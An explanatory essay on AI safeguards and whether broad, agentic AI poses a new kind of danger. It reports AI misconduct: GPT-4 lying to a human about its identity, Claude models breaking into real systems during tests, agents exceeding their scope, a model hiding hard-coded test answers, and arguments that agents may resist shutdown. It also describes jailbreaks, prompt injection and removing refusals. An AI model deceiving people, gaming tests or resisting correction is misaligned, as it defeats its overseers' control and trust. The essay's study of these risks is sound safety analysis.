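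*Refusal training* teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. Developers reward the model for refusing examples of these requests and for answering harmless ones that look similar. But the model's only input is the text of a request, and a toxicologist and a poisoner may write the same text. Developers therefore have to choose between a strict model that refuses honest users and a lenient one that helps anyone who gives a plausible reason.

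CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, distinguishes between whether a model has dangerous knowledge and whether it will give that knowledge to a terrorist. It predicts that all leading models will eventually have the knowledge, and says there appear to be no plans to measure systematically how they respond to people who ask for help with terrorism. How reliably models refuse is therefore poorly known, and it varies between developers. When British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it helped with offensive hacking without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Even models that usually refuse can comply when given a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get around their training to refuse.

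Refusals are also a poor fit for biological design tools. Chan and colleagues point out that a model of DNA or protein sequences can't recognize a user's intent or decline a request. They also cite a test in which language models' refusals were a poor guide to how risky their protein designs were.

*Monitoring* looks for misuse while people are using a system. Software scans requests and answers, limits how many requests each user can make, and flags unusual patterns for a person to review. It can catch a harmful series of questions even when each one looks innocent. But because attackers are rare, most of the users it flags may be innocent. Suppose 100 of a company's 100 million users are planning an attack, and its software flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. The company therefore needs further checks before acting on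 a flag, and some of those checks will intrude on honest users' privacy.

*Restricted access* limits who can use a system and how. A developer can publish a model's weights, give them to vetted researchers, or keep them and let customers send requests to its own servers. Chan and colleagues consider this the most important of the safeguards because enforcing the others depends on it. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without monitoring and train it further to remove its refusals. Researchers have done this to an open-weight model and recovered dangerous information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

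Closed access also has drawbacks. Sandbrink notes that open release makes further research easier and can help people understand the risks, and that giving only some groups access to powerful tools could entrench inequality. Developers of biological tools don't seem to be weighing these drawbacks against the danger of misuse, since a survey cited by Chan and colleagues found no correlation between how open a tool was and whether it had capabilities relevant to misuse.

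### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can still *remove dangerous material* from the model's training data. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of K3 announced in October 2026, and measured the effect.

Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at hacking as training continued. The company traced this to security-related material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, and removed both while keeping the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code chosen by the attacker.

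A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of these tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The older K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The removal reduced the upgrade's gain from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7, or by about a sixth.

The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but this would barely slow down an attacker with several targets. If the attacker needs to exploit only one of three such flaws, and success on each is independent, either version would succeed more than 99% of the time. The attacker could also use another model, such as DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which Moonshot reports scored 85.7% on the same test.

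The released model is a strong programmer despite the filtering. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, though this doesn't show what the unfiltered version would have scored. Filtering also makes the model less useful to defenders, who look for the same flaws in order to repair them. Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid advancing what AI can do in hacking, and that the model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

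Much of hacking is ordinary programming skill, which probably explains why removing the security material had so little effect. People can also put excluded knowledge back into a model, even in biology, where the dangerous material might seem easier to separate out. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Chan and colleagues describe how other researchers then trained it further on 110 such viruses and restored a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Another technique, *weight locking*, alters the published weights to make further training less effective, but informed attackers have recovered some capabilities from locked models too.

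### Checks at physical bottlenecks

A biological design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it. Many people who need synthetic DNA order it from a company, which can verify the customer and check the order against a database of dangerous sequences. In 2023 Sandbrink called for governments to make this screening mandatory, because suppliers were only doing it voluntarily. Three years later, Chan and colleagues note that there is still no binding system for verifying the screening.

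This check works no matter which model the customer used, if any, so publishing a model's weights does not remove it. But AI tools can redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles anything in the database. Researchers who discovered this told the suppliers before publishing, and updated software now catches many more of these designs. Screening can also miss a dangerous order split among several suppliers, unless they share information. Benchtop machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory avoid the suppliers' checks, so Chan and colleagues want manufacturers to build tamper-resistant screening into them.

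Few other kinds of misuse have such a convenient bottleneck. A fraudster needs only a phone or an email account, and hacking software works as soon as someone runs it. The closest equivalent safeguards are blocking suspicious payments and fixing software flaws, which banks and software companies already do.

Combining safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each have a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is one in ten. Refusals, monitoring and restricted access come close to the second case when a model's weights are published, because an attacker can then remove all three at once. Gene-synthesis screening, which an attacker can't remove this way, adds more protection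 than a fourth safeguard inside the model would, even if it is no more reliable.

### Safeguards against proxy optimization

The most direct remedy is to limit how strongly the system optimizes the measure. In Gans's example of a language model with three outputs, always choosing the output with the highest score reduced average acceptability from 0.743 to 0.4. Choosing at random from the top-scoring half of the model's ordinary outputs would instead raise it to 0.88, because the most acceptable output would make up 96% of that half and the top-scoring one only 4%.

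Jessica Taylor proposed this method in *Quantilizers* (2016). A system that picks at random from the best-scoring tenth of ordinary options can make any particular harm at most ten times as likely as ordinary choice would, however bad the measure is. Picking from the best half lowers that limit to twice as likely. The guarantee is only useful if the ordinary options are fairly safe, and small risks still add up over many choices. The system also gives up the very best options, so a company that profits from every extra minute of watch time has a reason not to use it.

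Another remedy is to use *several measures instead of one*. This works if an option that scores too highly on one measure is unlikely to score too highly on the others. Watch time and the number of visits may both rise because people find an app hard to stop using, so using both adds little protection. Asking users afterward whether the time was well spent could add more.

How a company combines the measures also matters. Suppose video A scores 10 for watch time and 1 for satisfaction, and video B scores 5 for each. Adding the scores puts A ahead, 11 to 10, but ranking each video by its lower score puts B ahead, 5 to 1. With a sum, a very high score on a bad measure can outweigh the other measures. In the ranking experiments on real feeds, changing the objective reduced hostility a little and reduced use slightly or not at all, so such changes need not do a platform serious harm.

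*Outside audits* measure what the operator doesn't. The European Commission's investigation of TikTok shows how an audit can work without access to a system's code. According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026), investigators spent two and a half years developing their tools. They obtained internal documents and data, and analyzed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They kept their test methods secret so that platforms couldn't optimize for the test, which would be another case of Goodhart's law.

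The Commission concluded that TikTok's feed creates "rabbit holes" by showing people more and more of whatever they have interacted with, including videos about sadness and body image. TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but the Commission found that the company had not analyzed them properly or introduced suitable safeguards. These findings are preliminary, and TikTok can challenge them.

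Companies can run better experiments than outsiders because they control the feed, but the experiments themselves can cause harm. Martin also describes an internal TikTok review of a control group, about 10% of users, from whom the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 was in that group. The case does not establish what caused the death, but it is a strong reason to limit how long a company can withhold a protection to measure its effect.

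*User controls* let people correct the system themselves. The Commission found TikTok's controls ineffective. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. One likely reason is that a user who taps the button once may then watch hundreds of videos, and the system learns from how long each one plays. The Commission wants TikTok to base its recommendations instead on what people explicitly say they want. That would give the controls more weight, although people don't always ask for what is good for them.

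The last remedy is to *switch the system off*. A feed can't resist this, and the platform can show the newest posts first in the meantime. The usual obstacle is that the operator would lose income, so the power to switch it off is most useful when held by someone who doesn't share that income. Switching a feed off also doesn't undo its earlier effects, such as the accounts that people on X had started following.

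### The same safeguards on the wrong hazard

Refusal training doesn't help with a video feed because the videos start when a viewer opens the app, without any request to refuse. Removing dangerous material does little more. The Commission deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including "what I eat in a day" clips. Officials said such videos could look harmless individually but do damage through repetition, particularly to young and vulnerable people. A filter that checked each video separately would let all of them through.

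A better objective does not protect against a malicious user. If a poisoner asks an honest predictor which dose is lethal, an accurate answer helps the poisoner, so making the predictor more accurate makes the problem worse.

Karnofsky's safeguard for tool AI is that a person reviews the plan before deciding whether to act on it. This assumes that the person means well, but when someone uses a chatbot to plan a crime, the reviewer is the criminal. Human approval works against misuse only if it comes from somebody else, such as the company that receives an order for DNA.

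Even an honest reviewer can't keep up with a feed. If a platform shows a billion videos a day and checking each choice takes five seconds, reviewing them all would take about 174,000 people working eight hours a day. They would also be checking one choice at a time, although the harm comes from the sequence. People can still approve the measure the feed optimizes, the weights and any major change to them, because those decisions are rare. Approving each decision is practical and well worth the delay when the decisions are rare and irreversible, such as launching a missile.

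The other safeguards do not transfer well either.

| Safeguard | Wrong hazard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring users for misuse | A harmful feed | No user is doing anything wrong, so there is nobody to flag |
| Restricted access | A harmful feed | An age limit can protect children, but the ranking stays the same for everyone else |
| Gene-synthesis screening | A harmful feed or a flattering chatbot | Nobody orders anything |
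| Weaker optimization | Misuse | A fairly good answer may be all an attacker needs |
| Several measures | Misuse | A dangerous answer can be accurate, clear and satisfying to the user |
| User controls | Misuse | The attacker chooses the settings |
| Switching the system off | Misuse | Honest users lose a hosted model too, and downloaded copies keep running |

Outside audits are an exception, since they can help against either hazard if the tests suit it. Auditors checking for misuse would measure uplift and try to get past the system's refusals before release, while those auditing a feed have to study its effects on people after release.

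Influence through a chatbot's answers needs mostly the same remedies as a feed, even though people usually try to make chatbots safe with refusals. If someone asks a chatbot whether they were right to shout at a friend, a refusal would be unhelpful and monitoring would find nothing suspicious. The developer has to stop using users' approval as the measure of a good answer, or test for flattery separately. Refusals and monitoring become relevant again when the user has an aim, as when a political campaign tells the chatbot to persuade voters.

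### How EU law divides the ground

The European Union regulates the two kinds of system mainly under separate laws. The Digital Services Act covers online platforms, including their recommender systems, and the AI Act has rules for the developers of general-purpose AI models.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has to comply** | Online platforms, with extra duties for the largest | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" |
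| **Main extra duties** | Assess and reduce risks from the design of the service, including its algorithms | Evaluate the model, test it against attacks and report serious incidents |
| **Largest fine** | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Enforcement in 2026** | Preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta | Enforcement powers since 2 August, and first requests for information on 24 August |

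The DSA's duties fit the hazard of proxy optimization because they concern effects on users, and the Commission doesn't have to show that anyone intended harm. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user and pay for independent audits.

The Commission began the year by focusing on the apps' design. In February it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll and similar features could put people into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that TikTok called the Commission's account false and meritless. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, reports that in July the Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram and told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or risk a fine.

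The rabbit-hole findings of 6 November went further, because they concern the ranking itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, they cover both TikTok's assessment of the risk and its measures to reduce it. Officials told reporters that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system. In September the Commission had also proposed a KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms to rely only on engagement when recommending content to children. This rule, still only proposed, would be an unusually specific legal limit on the use of a proxy.

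Enforcement of the AI Act is at an earlier stage. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent developers their first formal requests for information three weeks after these powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

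The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The TikTok investigators needed two and a half years to develop their tools, so a team of that size can probably examine only a few models closely.

The AI Act can require developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, but it has little power over someone who has already downloaded the weights. It also exempts openly released models from some of its duties, except for models that pose systemic risk, which matter most for misuse. Even for these models, an order to withdraw one would not delete the copies on people's computers.

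Some narrow optimizers fall outside both sets of rules. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, such as the hypothetical missile-launch system. A shop's pricing software is neither a social platform nor a general-purpose model, so harm from high prices falls mainly under competition law. The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products it already regulates.

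The AI Act only partly protects people from being influenced by a chatbot's answers. It bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behavior and are likely to cause significant harm, but everyday flattery would rarely meet that standard. Since August 2026 it has also required chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI. This helps against impersonation, but people can still enjoy being told they were right even when they know the adviser is a machine.

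## Whether breadth and agency together create a danger neither has alone

Safeguards against misuse work largely because a person still has to carry out the plan, and a supplier can turn that person away. A harmful feed can be remedied because its operator can change the formula or switch it off. An AI agent that is competent at many kinds of work may be able to carry out the plan without a person, and it may know enough about its operators to stop them from changing it or switching it off.

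Aguirre argues that systems combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence pose the most acute risks. People who hold similar views often call a system with high breadth, agency and capability "uniquely dangerous". That phrase can mean three different things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

| Claim | Meaning | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Worse** | A broad agent does more harm than a system with only its breadth or only its agency | Comparing one model with and without tools, and broad agents with narrow ones |
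| **More than the sum** | Agency adds more harm to a broad system than to a narrow one | Measuring harm for all four combinations |
| **New in kind** | A broad agent can do harm in a way that no other system can | An example of such harm, and a good reason why a narrow agent or a broad tool could not cause it |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a narrow tool does 1 unit of harm a year, a broad tool 3, a narrow agent 4 and a broad agent 10. Agency adds 3 units of harm to a narrow system and 7 to a broad one, so the broad agent does more harm than the separate effects of breadth and agency added together. But agency multiplies the narrow system's harm by 4 and the broad system's by only 3.3. Two people could therefore disagree about whether breadth and agency reinforce each other, depending on whether they compare differences or ratios. If the units are deaths or dollars, the total matters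 more than the ratio, so comparing differences is the better test.

Nobody has measured real-world harm for all four combinations, but one security flaw allows a rough comparison. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a now-fixed flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could make the assistant expose private data by sending a specially written email, without the user doing anything. This is *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read.

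A chatbot without tools that fell for the same trick could only have produced misleading text. A simple program that forwards mail by fixed rules has enough access to leak the data, but it can't follow an instruction in ordinary English. The leak required an assistant that could both understand the instruction and act on it, so in this case breadth and agency together created a danger that neither had alone. Attackers have long caused the same kind of harm by hiding commands in data that narrow database software then runs. An attacker also supplied the aim here, while the more worrying argument about broad agents concerns harm that no person wants.

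### The argument that correction can fail

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A process that optimizes strongly for a measure finds options where the measure and the real goal come apart.
2. Breadth brings overseers, money and the off switch within what a system can model and act on.
3. Agency removes the need for a willing person at each step.
4. Money, access and continued operation are useful for almost any goal.
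5. Therefore, a capable broad agent with a slightly wrong goal may have a reason to stop people from correcting it, and may succeed.

The boat that circled in a lagoon to collect points illustrates the first premise. Its mistake was harmless because anyone could stop the program, and nothing in the game represented the people who might stop it. A chess engine is safe for the same reason.

A broad agent's world includes people. In an early test, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the person asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses this example to argue that such systems are no longer mere tools.

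A harmful scheme that needs many people can fail because any of them may object. Suppose a scheme has 20 steps, each carried out by a different employee with a 10% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that nobody does so is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If one AI agent carries out all 20 steps, no employee has the chance to object, though the agent itself might refuse. Until recently, unreliability limited such agents. Aguirre points out that a system must be about 97% reliable at each of 20 steps to finish all of them half the time.

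Resources and survival are useful for most goals, which is called *instrumental convergence*. Omohundro's chess robot, which can't win games while it is off, is an early example. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified case, an agent can reach ten outcomes, one of which is being off. If it accepts a shutdown, it ends up off, and if it prevents the shutdown, it can choose any of the other nine. In 90% of the possible rankings of the ten outcomes, the best one is among those nine, so the agent does better by preventing the shutdown.

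This result is about perfect planners with random goals. Developers don't choose goals at random, and they can train a model to stop when someone asks it to. The incentive to prevent interruptions also depends on the job. If an agent has an hour of work and a 1% chance of being interrupted, disabling the interruption can raise its chance of finishing by at most one percentage point. If tampering carries a 5% chance of being caught and shut down, leaving the off switch alone is the better plan. An agent that runs a business for years is much more likely to face an interruption, so it has more to gain from preventing one.

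Joseph Carlsmith set out narrower conditions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He is concerned with systems that have three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as research, engineering or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: they make and carry out plans, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what they could achieve by gaining power over people and their surroundings.

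Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and later raised this to more than 10%.

Breadth is not one of his conditions. The part of breadth that matters most here is strategic awareness. A system that knew nothing about poetry or tax law could still be dangerous if it understood one company's network, staff and security procedures. Broad training on human text tends to provide strategic awareness automatically, because so much of the text describes people gaining and losing power. The developer of a narrow system would usually have to add it deliberately.

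### What broad agents can do without help

The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute then built a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in.

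In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had compromised the new network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in the 11 it finished, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

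GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier test networks.

The conditions favored the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company.

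It is still strong evidence that agency removes the need for a willing person at each step. Under OpenAI's rules, a model can reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. The institute says its results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached that level.

The result also supports the premise about breadth. A model that can get past a company's security might be able to get past some of the controls its developer uses to contain it. But people had asked these models to break in, so the test provides no evidence about whether they would do it unasked.

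### What they do when nobody wants it

Accidents provide some evidence on this question. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during hacking tests. A setup mistake had connected each model to the open internet, although it had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

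The models had false information about where they were and were attempting a task that people had given them, so their behavior is weak evidence of a drive for power. It does show that a capable agent can turn a setup mistake into a break-in that nobody intended. Grey and Segerie expect most real AI risks to have mixed causes, and these cases involved both human error and a model that was good at hacking.

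Other agents have exceeded their instructions more clearly. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a METR investigation found that agents given an impossible task looked for a way out and collaborated on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI then built a test of whether models go beyond their assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI also says GPT-6 Astra is better at respecting security boundaries.

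In OpenAI's test, the newer and generally more capable model overstepped less, which counts against the idea that more capable agents must overstep more. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, but this result shows that developers can at least change how models behave in tests.

It is harder to establish whether training has changed how models behave outside alignment benchmarks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it may only have taught models to do well on the benchmarks. A model might also behave well only when it suspects a test. If it suspected a test in 95% of test cases, testers would see its ordinary behavior in only 5% of them.

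### Whether people could still correct them

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It assessed the risk of *rogue deployments*, in which agents operate without their developer's knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner's summary of the findings, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it highly robust.

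Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behavior in general. If they did, the report considers catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Anthropic is therefore more confident that its models lack such misalignment than that it could contain a model that had it.

METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess agreed with Anthropic's that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but they thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its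 methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues based this fairly lightweight review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change.

Limited capability will offer less protection as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The models that beat Zero Energy came from a different company, and hacking is only one of the abilities a rogue agent would need. Still, the institute's results make limited capability a less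 reliable reason for confidence than it was in July.

Correction can also fail because nobody notices the problem. One of Anthropic's four break-ins happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some relevant ones. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The delay is therefore not evidence that the model hid anything. No agent in these incidents prevented its developer from correcting it. The incidents support parts of the argument, but the conclusion is still a prediction.

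### A malicious person with a broad tool

One objection is that a malicious person using a capable chatbot already combines breadth and agency, so the combination has existed for years and is nothing special.

For deliberate crimes, this is largely right. A person still supplies the harmful aim when the chatbot has tools, but that person can do more. If an attacker had a version of the model without safeguards, $100,000 would pay for almost 600 attempts on networks like Zero Energy, at $168 a run. The attacker would not have to recruit hackers, any of whom might go to the police. Agency therefore makes misuse of a broad system worse. The uplift trials could not show this because a person had to carry out every step in the laboratory.

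The objection does not cover harm that nobody wants. If a criminal using a chatbot has second thoughts or gets arrested, the scheme usually stops. An agent with a mistaken goal might continue even if everyone involved wanted it to stop.

### Narrow systems that are just as dangerous

A narrow AI system could also kill millions, as in the hypothetical case of the missile-launch system. But people would have to give that system control of the missiles, whereas a broad agent might gain access that nobody meant to give it.

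Narrow software has also spread out of control. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he intended. It disrupted an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. It relied on a few security weaknesses, and administrators contained it within days, partly by fixing them.

Even narrow agents can disable an off switch. In Leike and colleagues' grid world, a very simple agent can learn to press a button that prevents people from interrupting it. So if broad agents pose a new kind of danger, it must involve more than the possibility that they escape control or resist a shutdown.

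The claim is stronger when it is about how a system responds to a correction it has never encountered. If the designers moved the button in the grid world, the simple agent would need more practice to find it. Morris's program couldn't look for a new weakness after administrators had fixed the old ones. A broad agent could read about a new security procedure, work out how it operates and look for a way around it. It could also try to persuade any person the procedure depended on.

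An AI system seems to need both breadth and agency to resist new corrections in many domains without any person wanting it to. A broad tool could help someone resist corrections, but would need that person to act, and a narrow agent could resist them only within the domain it understood. This is the strongest argument that combining breadth and agency creates a new kind of danger. The Zero Energy results show that models have some of the necessary skills, but no evidence described here shows an agent using them to resist its own correction.

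Narrow agents are not sharply distinct from systems that combine breadth and agency. A narrow hacking agent that could find new flaws in computer networks might resist many technical corrections without knowing anything about medicine or law. As an agent's domain grows to include more of the things people use to control it, the agent gradually becomes more like a system with both breadth and agency.

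### Breadth as a source of safety

Breadth might also make agents safer. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini consider agents that use a language model to reason and that keep their goals and plans in ordinary language. People can tell such an agent what they want instead of designing a numerical reward, and can read its plans. If told to win a boat race, an agent that understands English should know that it has to finish the course rather than circle in a lagoon collecting points.

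This seriously challenges the first premise, because broad understanding can narrow the gap between the measure and the real goal. A modern agent asked to book a cheap flight rarely produces an absurd result, even though the request leaves a lot unsaid.

But an agent can understand what people want without doing it. *Aren't AIs just tools?* cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the general problem. Some users reported that it moved these shortcuts into other files, where they were harder to find, which suggests it could tell they weren't what the user wanted. That model is old, but developers still train agents by reinforcement learning on task results. An agent's behavior therefore depends on what its training rewarded as well as on the goal someone typed.

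Breadth can make an agent's mistakes less common but more serious. Suppose it cuts harmful misunderstandings by 99% but makes the average one a thousand times as damaging, because the agent controls more. Expected harm then rises tenfold. If the agent's work is easy to reverse, so that the average mistake is only ten times as damaging, expected harm falls by 90%. Whether breadth makes an agent safer overall therefore depends heavily on what the agent can control.

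### Danger as a matter of the control people grant

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes what a system can do from the power it has over its surroundings. They argue that an organization would normally want a system to prove reliable on less important tasks before trusting it with critical ones. Organizations can also limit the system's access, monitor it and install fail-safes. Genewein and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor's work for the possibility that AI's effects will be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt.

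Much of the evidence fits this view. The missile-launch system is dangerous because of what people connected it to, and the same language model can be a chatbot or an agent depending on the software around it. If people kept every agent's permissions small and its actions reversible, most of the argument about correction would be weak.

People may grant more control than they realize. Anthropic's testers wrongly believed that the models had no internet access, and the AI Security Institute gave its models extra access to Zero Energy by mistake. Specialists in AI security were running the tests in both cases. The models also extended their initial access by hacking.

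Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing when an agent can't easily exceed its permissions, and less so when the agent is very good at finding security flaws. A record of reliable work also provides less reassurance if the agent can tell which tasks are tests. There is also commercial pressure to remove human checks, since the people who decide how much control to give an agent often gain from giving it more. Their view is still a good guide to prevention, because limiting access helps whether an agent has a bad goal, misunderstands a request or falls for a malicious email.

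### Strict liability for the combination

Aguirre proposes rules that depend on how many of his three properties a system has. The Keep the Future Human website lists four measures: liability, oversight of computing power, caps on computing power, and safety standards that become stricter as risk increases.

Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if nobody proves it was careless. Courts already apply this rule to some unusually dangerous activities, such as transporting explosives. Aguirre would apply it to anyone who creates or hosts a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable. Executives could also be personally liable for gross negligence.

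A developer could claim a *safe harbor* by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, that it used relatively little computing power, or that it was reliably safe and controllable. The safe harbor would restore the usual rule that victims have to prove fault. Separate tiers would determine what the developer had to do before training and release.

| System | Before training | Before release |
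|---|---|---|
| **Weak in all three properties** | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Strong in one** | Nothing | Depends on the risk and use |
| **Strong in two** | Register with the government | Get approval for a safety case and independent audits |
| **Strong in all three** | Get approval for a safety and security plan | Guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm and include a kill switch that nobody can remove |
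| **Above the computing caps** | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The prohibition would last until an international agreement lifted the caps.

Strict liability suits AI systems that are both broad and agentic because fault is hard to prove when nobody fully understands why an agent acted as it did. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm, an expected cost of $10 million. A safeguard that costs $4 million a year would halve the chance, preventing $5 million in expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer saves money by adopting it. If victims have to prove fault and succeed only one time in five, the safeguard reduces the developer's expected damages by just $1 million, so the developer has no financial reason to pay for it.

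Aguirre also wants *joint and several* liability, under which a victim can recover the full damages from any of the companies responsible, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. This could have helped the organizations whose systems Anthropic's models broke into during tests built by an outside partner. They would not have had to work out whether Anthropic or the partner was to blame.

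The threat of damages works less well as the possible harm grows. A company worth $50 billion that caused $1 trillion in harm could pay for at most 5% of it, and no payment would help after an irreversible catastrophe. Aguirre accepts that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale risks and sees regulation as necessary in the long run. Strict liability might also discourage companies from looking for evidence against themselves. Anthropic found its fourth break-in by searching its own records, so a liability law would need to require companies to keep such records and report incidents.

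The safe harbor for passive systems may be much smaller than it looks. To qualify, a system must be largely unable to perform complex tasks alone, "even under modest modification". Adding tools and a loop to a leading chat model is a modest modification, so few of these models would qualify. Aguirre acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. He suggests training models with limited planning ability, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do.

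The models that beat Zero Energy probably count as strong in all three properties by Aguirre's definitions. METR's review suggests that even a detailed safety argument from a leading company falls well short of the guarantee he would require. If a government adopted the tiers today, it might have to order companies to withdraw products already on sale. Aguirre intended to discourage such systems, but when he wrote in March 2025, developers had not yet crossed the threshold he described.

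Lighter rules for everything else would also need exceptions. Aguirre says an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive, because people might misuse it. The same reasoning applies to a narrow system that controls missiles. Regulators would therefore have to consider the worst harm a system could do, as well as how many of the three properties it has.

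Even strict liability requires a victim to show that the product caused the harm, and a person who became slightly more hostile toward political opponents could almost never show that a video feed was responsible. Legal duties to test a feed's effects and change its objective, like those in the EU's Digital Services Act, address that harm better than lawsuits do.
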